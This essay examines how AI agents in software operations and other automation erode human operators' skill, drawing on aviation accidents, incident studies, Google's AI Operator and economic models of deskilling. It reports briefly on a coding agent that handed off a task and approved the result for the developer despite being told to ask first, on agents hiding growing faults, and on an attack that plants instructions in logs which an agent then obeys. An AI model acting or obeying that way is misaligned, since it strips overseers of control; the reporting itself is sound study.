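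On the other hand, the agent frees enough hours for a reserve. The full team had 40 spare hours a week before the agent and has 190 with it. If the company kept 60 of those hours open and cut the rest, the team could handle the 60-hour surprise while the agent was running, which it could not do before without overtime. But if the agent was down during the surprise, the smaller team would have 110 hours of staff time for 260 hours of work.

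## When the agent runs out of answers and the problem returns to people

An agent can leave its team in trouble without breaking down. It can keep compensating for a growing fault until it has nothing left to try, then pass the fault to an engineer who has very little time to respond.

Suppose an online service needs 10 servers, runs on 12 and may use at most 20. A new release contains a fault that makes the service need one more server every hour. Without automation, the service starts to struggle after two hours and an engineer gets a call. She can keep adding servers for another eight hours while she looks for the cause, and customers notice little. If an agent adds the servers instead, everything looks normal for ten hours. The engineer gets a call only when the service reaches its limit and customers start to see errors, so she no longer has those eight hours to find the cause.

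She may also have lost the easiest repair, which is to go back to the previous version. That is usually possible two hours after a bad release, but after ten hours her colleagues may have released dozens of changes of their own, and going back would remove those too, including any security fixes. In *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google uses AI to run its services, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" and expect it to get worse as AI tools write more code.

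The agent was sensible to add servers, and if the extra demand had faded by itself, everyone could have slept. The harm came from the agent not telling the engineer. If it had alerted her when it reached 14 servers, she would still have had six hours to respond.

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, call this decompensation, in which a system uses up its capacity to adapt while the trouble keeps growing. Doctors use the same word when the body can no longer compensate for a weak heart. Decompensation is one of the three kinds of breakdown in Woods's theory of graceful extensibility.

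People who compensate well can hide trouble too. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that staff fill gaps so effectively that others do not see how brittle the system is and may cut the resources the staff rely on. Managers could easily make the same mistake about an agent that fills the gaps quietly, though staff who fill the gaps themselves at least know the gaps exist.

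### Flight 006 and the autopilot's limit

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles. After some turbulence, the automatic controls slowed the engines and then sped them up again, but the outermost engine on the right wing did not respond. About a minute and a half later, it went out.

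With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll right. The proper remedy is the rudder, the tail surface that swings the nose left or right, but this autopilot could not use it. It could only turn the control wheel, which tilts the wings, by up to about 23 degrees. *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorder.

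| Time | Control wheel turned left by | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° (the autopilot's limit) | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 64° right |

Until 10:13:43 the aircraft held its height with its wings nearly level. The signs of trouble were that the control wheel kept turning further left and the speed was falling. After the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft banked by 64 degrees in 67 seconds.

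The first officer noticed the falling speed and told the captain, who was dealing with the engine. The captain tried to descend by adjusting the autopilot, then switched it off so that he could lower the nose faster. Within four seconds of the last reading in the table, the control wheel was back at the centre, so the aircraft had lost even the autopilot's inadequate correction. It rolled over and dived into cloud. The pilots thought their attitude instruments had failed, but the investigators concluded that the crew had become disoriented and could not believe the readings. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. The dive had torn off parts of the tail, and two people were seriously injured.

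The initial fault was fairly ordinary. The airline's manual did not class the loss of one engine in cruise as an emergency. The same engine had lost thrust on two other flights in the previous four days, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude. The captain of Flight 006 had never had an engine fail in the air, but he had handled the failure on 11 simulator flights. Under Boeing's training manual, pilots were supposed to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and to keep a firm hold on the controls when switching off the autopilot. The captain did not use the rudder before he lost control.

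Lack of training therefore does not explain the accident well. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. It also considered boredom and fatigue, either of which could have slowed a crew at that hour. The recorder data show that the autopilot kept the aircraft looking nearly normal for as long as the problem was easy to fix. An agent with restricted permissions is in a similar position to this autopilot, because it may work harder and harder with its few tools on a problem that a person could solve with a different tool.

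### Eighteen aviation cases re-examined

A single accident can't show whether a pattern is common. Woods (2025), in the lecture slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, summarises a study in which Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They used process tracing centred on the automation, following each case step by step to find where the crew's understanding, the machine's behaviour and the real situation no longer matched, and how the crew or the machine resolved the mismatch.

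Several of their findings match the sequence on Flight 006. Automated systems sometimes hid the misbehaviour of other automated systems. When one system compensated for another, it could put the aircraft into unusual states that were even harder for crews to recover from. Automation could also override the crew's attempts to fix a worsening situation.

Rayo and colleagues also found "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control", which they attribute to the difficulty of managing the automation's settings. Crews could be unsure which system or person controlled a function, and the automation might change its own settings without clearly showing the change. An automation failure could speed events up, or occur during a busy stage of flight when the crew had less time to diagnose it than they expected. Safeguards meant to catch such failures could miss them or raise false alarms that led crews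 to do the wrong thing.

An operations team might use an AI agent to supervise one program that adds servers and another that restarts failed components. Each of the three can correct for the others. Woods points out that people who monitor automation that is itself monitoring other automation need new ways to see what is going on.

The study cannot show how often compensation ends badly, because all eighteen flights had gone wrong. It would not include flights that landed on time after automation quietly corrected a fault. Woods also lists the findings without saying how many cases showed each one. The cases involved conventional automation, which follows fixed rules and, unlike an AI agent, cannot explain in words what it has tried.

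Woods proposes that every part of a system, human or machine, should adapt before it reaches its limits, and he cites a demonstration with flight-deck automation. For an agent, that would mean reporting how much of its capacity to adjust it has used, even when the service appears to be running normally. The drawback is more calls to operators, many about problems the agent would have solved.

### People in software incidents

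*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) examines the role of automation in software failures. It draws on the VOID, a public collection, run by Courtney Nash, of more than 10,000 reports that companies have written about their software failures. Her team searched the collection for terms such as "automation" and "load balancer" and found 459 reports. After coding these by hand, they kept 189 and recorded whether automation had detected the fault, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it. In 75% of the incidents that involved automation, people had to step in to resolve them.

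Nash's figure could come from an excellent agent or a poor one. It is weak evidence of how often automation needs help, because companies rarely publish a report on a fault that a program fixed before anyone noticed. In the invented on-call team, people handle only 8% of events, or 32 a year. If the company published reports on those 32 and on ten others that the agent resolved, people would have had to step in for 76% of the published incidents.

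The study is better evidence that the kinds of tools that detect and solve incidents also cause them and make repairs harder. A company that counts only the successful repairs will therefore overestimate what it gains from automation. Nash's reports mostly concern older, rule-based automation, and companies choose which failures to publish and what to admit about them.

### What the engineer receives

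With the agent in place, unusual events have risen from 5% to 62.5% of what the on-call engineers handle. An engineer who assumed that an alarm had a familiar cause used to be right 19 times out of 20, but would now be right only three times out of eight. The 12 familiar events that still reach engineers are also suspect, because the agent resolved 368 others of the same kinds and something probably stopped it from resolving these. For example, a disk that the agent could not clear may be full for a new reason.

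The changed mix has one advantage. When most alarms were routine, an engineer had to notice which ones were strange. Now the call itself is a sign that the problem is unusual, and a team that understands this can drop its routine assumptions sooner.

The engineer also has to deal with whatever the agent has done. *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a conference talk by Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, describes how engineers are called after the automation has already masked the problem or tried to solve it. They then have to work out what the automation did as well as what is wrong. In one incident Reed recounts, engineers dealing with an outage asked an AI to copy a single feature from one version of a service to another, and the code it produced caused a second outage. In another, a developer told the coding agent Claude to ask before changing a phrase, but Claude gave the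 job to a second agent and then approved the result on the developer's behalf. Reed collected these stories from colleagues across the industry, so they show that such things happen but not how often.

Google has tried to make the return of control less abrupt. Its agent, AI Operator, is the first to respond to many alerts. It investigates several possible causes in parallel, chooses a repair, waits to see whether the alert clears, and tries something else if it doesn't. If it can't find the cause, or if the case falls outside its safe limits, it immediately passes the incident to an engineer and posts its whole investigation so that the engineer doesn't have to start from scratch.

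The posted history should help an engineer recover situation awareness, and it is much more than the crew of Flight 006 got. But it comes from an investigation that failed. If the agent wrongly ruled out the true cause, an engineer who trusts the record will skip it too. Woods reports another study in which AI help could be useful or harmful depending on the difficulty of the problem, and the AI's explanations did not improve the joint result. The history also arrives only after the agent gives up or reaches a limit, so its value depends on how soon the agent recognises that it is stuck.

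### The case that people will not be needed

Most of this would matter much less if agents learned to handle unusual events too. Papapanagiotou and colleagues nearly predict this. They call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with growing systems, and they expect engineers to move from responding to incidents to designing the limits within which agents work. Google is preparing for developers to produce up to four times as many changes with AI, and no one can review or repair that much by hand.

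The argument is strong because a language model has been exposed to far more failures than any engineer sees in a career. A fault that is new to one team may have happened at many other companies, so the agent may recognise it. Agents also don't get tired.

A team could become much worse at handling surprises while its company became safer. Suppose that before the agent arrived, the on-call engineers faced 20 unusual events a year and failed to contain two of them, and that lack of practice has since raised their failure rate from 10% to 50%.

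| Unusual events the agent resolves | Left for people | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 |

An agent that resolves 18 of the 20 halves the number of failures, even though the engineers are five times as likely to fail as before. An agent that resolves 16 leaves the company with as many failures as it had without one, and an agent that resolves only ten leaves it with more. If lost practice only doubled the engineers' failure rate, to 20%, resolving ten would be enough to match the old result.

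Nobody has measured the failure rates in this example, and the table treats all failures as equally harmful, though the events a good agent can't handle could easily be the most damaging. The table also counts an event as resolved only if the agent really fixed it. Still, the calculation shows that the outcome depends on how well agents handle surprises. Agents that can handle most surprises may make up for the operators' decline, while agents that are good at routine work and mediocre at surprises leave a company worst off. A company that expects its agents to improve also has to get through the years before they do.

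### How good agents are at repairs

The most quoted numbers are out of date. In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a talk for engineers, Budichenko cites a test on 335 real failures from three large companies' systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of monitoring data. The best agent identified the cause in 11.34% of cases, and the models gave confident explanations whether they were right or wrong. That agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024 and has replaced several times since. The result shows how hard it was for agents at that time to diagnose failures from raw monitoring data, but it should carry almost no weight in decisions about current ones.

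According to Google's account, its AI Operator is in daily use and has worked on thousands of incidents. It repairs the service by itself in minor incidents, but for critical operations it proposes a repair that an engineer must accept. Papapanagiotou and colleagues show one incident that it diagnosed and fixed correctly and one that it got wrong, but they give no overall success rate.

The gains Google reports come from tools that help people. One gives the engineer on call a single likely cause and steps for checking it. In a randomised comparison, it cut the average time to contain an incident by 10%. Another gathers the relevant charts and logs on one screen. Google says it cut that time by roughly 44% for the incidents it supports, but doesn't describe how it made the comparison. Both figures are averages over incidents that were probably mostly familiar, and Google has an interest in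 showing that its AI works.

Even so, these results weaken the pessimistic case. An engineer who is out of practice but has a good summary of the evidence may do as well as a practised engineer used to do with a dozen screens. If so, the assumed 50% failure rate could be far too high.

The audit by Zhao and colleagues found no controlled comparison for the few agents that can change a live service, so published research does not establish how often they succeed. Their success rate could rise quickly if companies give agents wider permissions.

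### Failures that are new to everyone

One reply to the objection is that any agent will eventually meet surprises it can't handle, because it learns from the past. Reed discusses Endsley's version of this argument, that machine learning works well with plenty of data but falls short in new situations because it has no model of cause and effect. The argument is more convincing for software that matches patterns than for an agent that queries logs, forms a hypothesis and tests it. People also rely on what they learned from old failures when they face new ones.

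The way companies deploy agents now gives the reply better support. Google grades autonomy on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 3, the highest at which AI Operator works, agents act alone only in well-defined situations, and people still handle the novel ones. Level 4 would cover complex incidents that no simple set of instructions fits, and Google treats it as a further step that an agent has to earn. New failures are also unlikely to stop appearing while developers are changing the software several times as fast as before.

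If agents did well on truly new incidents, this reply would fail. A fair test would use failures that happened after the model's training ended and that responders judged unlike anything they had seen. Agents and experienced teams would get the same information and permissions. Researchers would compare how often and how fast each restored the service, and measure how early the agents handed over the cases they could not solve.

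Google already tests its agents every night on recent real incidents, which is a good start. However, Google counts a repair as correct only if it matches what human experts verified, down to the exact program and version. That standard is sensible before allowing an agent to change a live service, but it would penalize an agent that found a different repair that also worked, and it can't be used on a problem that no expert has solved.

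### Faults that the agent shares with the system

However well an agent diagnoses failures, it can't help with one that disables it. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business spread to many seemingly unrelated services. Woods notes that outages at Microsoft's cloud and at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic, followed within about a month. A team whose agent depended on the same cloud as its service could have lost both at once.

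The agent can also stay online but be misled by the same fault that affects the rest of the system. If the monitoring data are corrupt, an agent that sees the system only through those data can't check them another way, while an engineer can phone a customer or go and look at the machine. Budichenko describes a deliberate version, in which an attacker makes an application write a malicious instruction into its own logs, and the agent obeys it when it reads the logs to investigate the incident.

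Adding a second agent to check the first helps only if the two fail in different ways. Rayo and colleagues found that hidden links between automated systems could make backups behave like a single point of failure. Google requires the agent that writes code to be isolated from the agent that tests it, so that one does not pass its mistakes to the other. Two isolated agents that run on the same model could still misread a situation in the same way.

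A company can check how strong this reply is by looking at records of its worst outages. If the agent was as available and accurate then as in ordinary weeks, shared faults would be a minor worry. If it was unavailable or wrong in most of those outages, a high success rate over the whole year would not be reassuring. Many companies could afford to run the agent on separate infrastructure, with its own login system and an independent source of data, which would weaken the reply.

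### Losing the agent itself

A company can also lose its agent when nothing else is wrong. The supplier may have an outage, raise the price, restrict what the model will do or retire it. The company may turn the agent off because it has done damage.

Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that can pause everything the agents are doing, block new actions or withdraw their permission to act alone across all of its services. Papapanagiotou and colleagues intend it for catastrophic, complex outages. A second safeguard automatically sends an agent's repair request to an engineer for approval when the risk is high or the system is behaving abnormally. Both are good precautions, but they return work to people at the worst moments, which is hard to reconcile with the view that preserving people's manual skills is counterproductive.

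When the on-call team loses its agent for a month, its eight engineers have to handle the familiar faults the agent normally deals with as well as the unusual ones, which means about 33 events instead of about three. Engineers who joined after the agent arrived would be meeting most of the common faults for the first time.

The best answer to this reply would be an independent replacement agent. If two agents from different suppliers each failed independently for one week a year, both would be down in the same week only about once in 52 years. The company would have to keep the second agent's permissions and knowledge of the system up to date, and show that it could take over in practice. There would be stronger evidence that operators' own capacity had become unnecessary if companies had lost an agent for weeks and kept their services running as well as before, without calling on people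 who remembered the old way of working.

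## Why the loss can feed on itself and resist reversal

In 2015, the accounting firm replaced the software that did several routine tasks, and only then discovered that its staff had forgotten how to do them. Several researchers think this kind of loss feeds on itself. According to *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), people who cannot take over when automation fails come to depend on it even more.

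### An accounting firm that dropped its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees that keeps the books of other companies. Among other tasks, its accountants record how assets such as cars, buildings and machines lose value. Tax law in that country treats this depreciation differently from accounting practice, so the accountants have to track both figures and the gap between them. If they leave the gap unadjusted for several years, it becomes very hard to trace.

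In 2008 the firm bought software that did nearly all of this. Accountants entered the purchase prices and chose a depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest, kept up with changes in the law and produced a finished tax report. In 2015 managers replaced it with a single company-wide system that lacked these functions, and the accountants went back to spreadsheets.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a firm whose staff could request features for a new system but did not know everything the old one had done. The firm left out a feature it considered a luxury, but that feature had allocated depreciation differences. Nobody did the allocation by hand, so the entries were missing for two years. The tax agency and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match, and the firm had to pay consultants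 from the old software's supplier to find the errors.

The researchers came across the problem by chance in November 2016, while interviewing 13 of the firm's staff about automation in general. They later interviewed the software's supplier and an accounting association, and returned to the firm's accountants as late as 2020, for a total of 25 interviews with 16 people. Only four of them had experienced the loss themselves, and they described it from memory. One accountant who struggled had never done the task before the software arrived, so she had no skill to lose. The firm used the software for more than a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years according to the later, fuller one. The case is good evidence that a firm can lose a skill without noticing, but weaker evidence about how that happens.

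### The loops in the accounting firm

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained the loss with a diagram of how each part of the situation raises or lowers the others. The accountants could reduce the burden of their work in two ways. Doing the work attentively improved their skill, which made it easier after a delay, while relying on the software made it easier at once.

An accountant who trusted the software stopped checking its results and following changes in tax law, and so forgot how to do the task. Doing it by hand then seemed harder, which made relying on the software more attractive.

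The organisation fell into a similar loop. The software improved the firm's results, so managers saw no reason to enforce training. They sent one expert user to outside courses and had that person teach the other accountants. One accountant recalled often not paying attention because the software already had the rules built in. Nobody tested the accountants' skills, and the expert user left when the firm dropped the software.

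The accountants' software could display the logic of its calculations, and the supplier offered training, but the accountants hardly used either. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may even have encouraged reliance, because people knew they could look things up if needed. For the same reason, an on-call team could easily neglect the records that an AI agent posts after each repair.

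The diagram fits the interviews, but the researchers took its basic pattern from a general management theory after hearing the story. There is little evidence for its step from lost skill to more reliance, since the software did nearly all the work from the start. Doing without the software clearly became harder over the seven years.

### How the firm recovered

The accountants did regain the skill. They opened old client files in the discontinued software and worked backwards from its answers, studied the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals. Managers held workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm decided to drop the software, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. One accountant who used to do this work on the side now spent most of her time on it, which she disliked. The firm later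 tried to automate some of the repetitive parts again, but this time it wanted the whole team to know how to do the work.

*AI Debris* (2026) cites this case in support of what it calls "capability debris", the idea that removing an AI system does not bring back the human ability it displaced. The accountants regained their ability only with effort.

They also had public tax rules, old files containing correct answers, and the supplier's consultants, who knew how to do the task. Operators may lack such help when something unexpected happens. A team that has lost the ability to diagnose unfamiliar faults has no correct answers to work back from.

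### Battu's model of adaptive capacity

Battu asks when a loss like this would become permanent. His model has three main quantities, each between 0 and 1. Adaptive capacity is z. Exploration, s, is how much people diagnose, test and look for alternatives themselves. AI use is a. AI changes exploration according to

s = s0 − αa

where s0 is the amount of exploration without AI and α is the amount that AI displaces. Capacity then changes over time according to

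dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The first part is growth. People build capacity by exploring, at a speed set by η, and the factor (1 − z) slows growth as capacity nears its maximum. The term z^γ makes growth depend on existing capacity. When γ is above 1, a team with little capacity gains disproportionately little from an hour of exploration, for example because it has no mentors left to explain what it finds. The second part is loss, which speeds up when people explore less and also depends on ρ.

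In Battu's example (η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, s0 = 0.85, α = 0.6), using AI at half intensity (a = 0.5) lowers a team's exploration from 0.85 to 0.55. A team that starts with a capacity of 0.5 then gains 0.275 per unit of time and loses 0.225, so its capacity grows until it settles at 0.71. A team that uses AI just as much but starts at 0.2 gains 0.070 and loses 0.090, so its capacity shrinks towards zero. The same happens to any team that starts below 0.29.

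| AI use (a) | Exploration (s) | Level where capacity settles | Threshold below which it shrinks to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.583 | Below 0.50 | None | Every starting level shrinks |

As AI use rises, the settling level falls and the threshold rises until they meet at a = 0.583. Beyond that point, capacity declines towards zero no matter how high it was. A small increase in AI use, such as from 0.57 to 0.6, can therefore cause a team that would have kept more than half its capacity to eventually lose all of it.

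Managers might see nothing wrong during the decline. Battu models ways of working as valleys separated by hills. A team can do well in its own valley with little capacity, but it needs capacity to cross to another. The rate of crossing falls exponentially as capacity drops. With his simulation settings and a hill of height 1, a team with a capacity of 0.71 crosses about a third as often as a team with 0.95, and a team with 0.5 about a sixteenth as often. Ordinary output would not show these differences until conditions changed and the team had to work in another way.

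### Why cutting AI use may not restore capacity

Suppose a team uses AI at 0.7 until its capacity has fallen to 0.25, and its managers then cut AI use to 0.5. A team that had always used AI at 0.5 would have settled at a capacity of 0.71. But this team's capacity is below the threshold for that level of use, 0.29, so it keeps falling. To reverse the decline, the managers would have to cut AI use further, for example to 0.25, where the threshold is 0.12. Economists and physicists call this dependence on a system's history, as well as on present conditions, hysteresis.

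If capacity falls below 0.05, even giving up AI completely does not restore it. The team then needs something that raises capacity directly, such as retraining, or a temporary change that speeds up learning. In Battu's simulation, AI use rises to its maximum, stays there for a while and returns to zero, but capacity never recovers.

With his example settings, though, a team has to lose about 95% of its capacity before this happens. At full AI use, the fall from 0.95 to 0.05 takes about five units of time. If people who do no exploring lose half their capacity every six and a half months, the rate that Tatel and Ackerman's review found for accuracy, the fall would take roughly four years.

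Recovery is more likely to be slow than to never happen. In the model, a team that stops using AI when its capacity has fallen to 0.5 gets back to 0.9 in about 1.2 units of time, or roughly a year on the same conversion. A team that waits until its capacity is 0.1 needs 5.7 units, or more than four years. Managers who judged the effort after twelve months could easily conclude that it had failed.

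### AI that adds to exploration

The results so far are for positive α, where AI displaces exploration. If α is negative, AI leads people to explore more, for example because it offers competing explanations for a fault and leaves the engineer to test them. With α = −0.1, full AI use raises exploration from 0.85 to 0.95 and the settling level from 0.95 to 0.99, and it lowers the threshold to about 0.01. More AI use then increases the team's capacity to adapt, so a manager can't tell from the amount of use alone whether that capacity is growing or shrinking.

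In Battu's example, a team can't reach the tipping point if α is below 0.35, because even full AI use leaves exploration above 0.5. A team with α = 0.3 that uses AI for everything ends up with a capacity of 0.71, the same as a team with α = 0.6 that uses it half as much. A company could therefore keep more capacity by changing how people work with AI than by rationing it.

Battu treats α as dependent on the interface, the organisation's routines and the user's ability. An answer that helps an expert search further may replace a novice's own search. Battu also suggests that people with less capacity may be more tempted to accept a finished answer, which would raise α as capacity falls. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described much the same loop for individual accountants.

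### The assumption behind the tipping point

Battu says his figures are illustrations, and he did not estimate any of them from data. A manager therefore cannot learn anything about a real team from the values 0.583 and 0.05.

The tipping point also depends on assuming that γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1 and everything else stays the same, the tipping point disappears. At a = 0.6, capacity then settles at about 0.74 instead of shrinking to zero as in Battu's example. Full AI use still cuts capacity severely, to 0.25, but any team that gives up AI returns to about 0.96. Whether the loss is permanent depends on how hard it is to rebuild a weak capability, and there is little evidence about that.

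The assumption looks doubtful for individuals, who usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but it is more plausible for organisations. Once a team's last experienced engineer leaves, nobody can explain old design decisions or notice that a newcomer's diagnosis is wrong, and the remaining members may gain little from exploring by themselves. However, in the model, capacity comes in from outside only if somebody deliberately invests in it, whereas a real company can hire people as long as the skill still exists elsewhere.

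*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) also treats hysteresis as conditional. In its model, losing skill makes people use more AI, but a team can get stuck only if this effect is stronger than the crowding that discourages AI use as adoption grows.

### The augmentation trap

Another economics paper, *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), models a lasting loss of skill without a tipping point. A decision-maker chooses how intensively a worker uses AI. AI raises output at once, but the worker's skill gradually moves towards a level that depends on how much work is left to practise on. In the model, someone who uses AI for half the work ends up with half of their potential skill.

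A decision-maker who foresees all of this may still choose AI, and with it a worse long-run outcome, because the gains come first. The example below uses the settings of one of the paper's charts. The AI is equally useful to novices and experts, a worker without AI produces 1 unit a year, and skill closes 30% of the distance to its new level each year. The strength of the AI, which varies in the paper, is 1 here. The table compares a patient decision-maker, who discounts the future by 10% a year, with a manager who discounts it by 50%.

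| | Patient decision-maker | Impatient manager |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of AI use | 12.5% | 31% |
| Output at first | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Time until output falls below 1 | 6.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Output in the long run | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Skill in the long run | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The patient decision-maker's choice makes sense because almost seven years of higher output are worth more to them than a small permanent loss afterwards. Caosun and Aral call this case steady-state loss. The impatient manager's choice also makes sense to the manager. But a worker with a long career ahead would discount the future less, and at a 10% discount rate the manager's choice is worth about 2% less than never using AI. They call this case the augmentation trap.

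In the model, a worker who stops using AI recovers lost skill, regaining half of it in a little over two years with these settings. History can still matter, because the decision to use AI depends on the worker's current skill. When AI's usefulness depends little on expertise, it can be optimal to let experienced workers keep practising and reach their full potential while AI takes over the work of novices, whose skill falls to zero. Small differences in managers' incentives can decide which path a worker takes.

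### Skill loss when people choose their own effort

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models workers who choose how much effort to make. More effort makes a worker more likely to move up to the next skill level, while forgetting moves workers down at a constant rate. Better AI lets workers reach the same result with less effort, so over time fewer reach the higher levels.

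Stronger AI can lower average output even if it reduces nobody's output at a given skill level, because fewer workers may be skilled. Suppose that unskilled workers produce 100 with either moderate or strong AI, while skilled workers produce 120 with moderate AI and 140 with strong AI. If 40% of the workforce is skilled under moderate AI and 10% under strong AI, average output drops from 108 to 104. Aouad and colleagues find that such a drop occurs only if skills fade fast enough. They expect it for newly learned and advanced skills, but think it unlikely for basic skills that people hardly forget.

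They also study AI that sometimes fails, where workers must decide how much effort to make before knowing whether the AI's output will be any good. If the AI's successful output improves but it fails as often as before, workers make less effort and are worse off each time it fails. Under some conditions this lowers average output. In their model the AI fails at random, but an agent is more likely to fail on unusual events, where an operator's effort matters most, so the model may understate the harm for operators.

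In this model, as in Caosun and Aral's, skills return once the AI is gone. The share of people at each skill level eventually depends only on present conditions, so a workforce that gives up AI gradually returns to its original mix of skills. In all three models, AI can raise output now and lower it later, and current output gives little warning of the decline. The models differ on whether withdrawing AI is enough to reverse the loss, mostly because of Battu's assumption about rebuilding a weak capability.

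The three models' agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because it partly follows from their assumptions. Caosun and Aral assume that any use of AI displaces practice, and Aouad and colleagues assume that AI and effort are substitutes. Neither model allows for people learning from AI, as the customer support workers did from their tool's suggestions. Battu's model does, if α is negative. None of the three uses data on operators or shows how common the loss is.

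### Why a firm may accept more loss than is good for everyone

Battu's model also covers a conflict between a company's interests and society's. A company that adopts AI gets the whole immediate gain, but others share the benefits of its workers' capacity. Experienced people publish their reasoning, help solve problems that affect several companies, and train newcomers who later work elsewhere. Battu gives capacity a weight of 0.035 when calculating the best choice for the user and 0.58 when calculating the best choice for society.

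With those weights, the user does best at full AI use, far beyond the tipping point, while society does best at about 0.47. Going from 0.47 to full use adds about 0.17 to the immediate benefit, but the capacity lost is worth 0.02 to the user and 0.33 to society. Battu chose the numbers for illustration and claims only that users choose more AI than is best for society when AI displaces exploration. He doesn't argue for keeping all exploration, since some of it is wasted effort and moderate AI use can benefit both the user and society.

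The accounting firm shows how such a shared benefit might work. It recovered partly because the software's supplier employed people who understood the task and the chamber of commerce could still teach it. If every company let an AI agent do the same work, each could reasonably but wrongly assume that it could hire help in an emergency. The company that sells the agent might not employ anyone who can repair its customers' systems by hand.

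Many companies would also bear only part of the harm from a failure. An online shop that can't take payments loses its own revenue, so it has a strong reason to keep engineers who can restore the service. But when a large cloud provider or a hospital's systems fail, other businesses or patients bear much of the harm.

Keeping people skilled also becomes less attractive as AI improves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers' engagement with a task as an investment that lowers output now and raises skill later. More reliable AI reduces the need for skill and, as Bainbridge argued, the practice people get, so a firm has to ask for more deliberate engagement to keep skill from falling. If failures are rare and mild, the firm may be right to stop asking for it. Stopping is more dangerous when failures are rare and severe, because a manager may leave the job before one happens.

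Even a far-sighted firm may lose the skills it pays to maintain. Caosun and Aral compare the problem to training. Economists have long thought companies provide too little of it because workers capture part of the return. An engineer who has spent four hours a week practising diagnosis can move to a competitor, which then has a skilled responder without having paid for the practice.

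## Dividing the work so that people keep making adjustments

Setting aside hours for practice is expensive, but a company can build practice into live work by changing how operators and the AI agent divide it. An engineer might diagnose a fault before she reads the agent's answer, take over the agent's job for a while, handle some cases herself, or steer the agent through its investigation.

### Diagnosing before seeing the agent's answer

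People tend to accept an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own, so some designers add a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes a person think at the moment of decision. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before AI, including checklists and the rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of an AI tool with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and swapped it for something similar in flavour with fewer. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, suggested swaps and gave reasons. One version made people choose before they saw the suggestion, then let them change their minds. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third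 showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion immediately and some had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Repeated the AI's mistake when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the success rate on the misleading meals without lowering the overall rate. People who went through them still did far worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The three versions worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people commit to an answer over making them wait half a minute.

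Participants found the forcing versions more complex, and they tended to catch more of the AI's mistakes with the versions they liked and trusted less. On average they liked the forcing versions only slightly less than the others (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale), a difference that could be chance. The steps also seemed to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than the rest. The share who got the whole swap right on misleading meals rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, though the second rise could also be chance. If a company makes the step optional, the engineers who most need it may skip it.

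Forcing steps do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. The designs did worst among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

These experiments measured decisions that people made with the AI at hand, so they do not show whether someone who always diagnoses first can still diagnose alone a year later. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes closer. Some learners in the study received feedback that prompted them to think about how they were using an AI assistant. They handed less of the thinking to the assistant, and on a test without AI they scored close to people who had never had one. The guided tutor at the Turkish school had much the same result. Matching people who never had AI may be enough for an operator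 who only wants to keep a skill, though it is disappointing for a newcomer who hopes to learn faster.

A doctor who diagnoses first seems to lose little of the AI's help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 clinicians. In each order, the clinician and the AI made separate assessments, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% when clinicians had only their usual reference sources.

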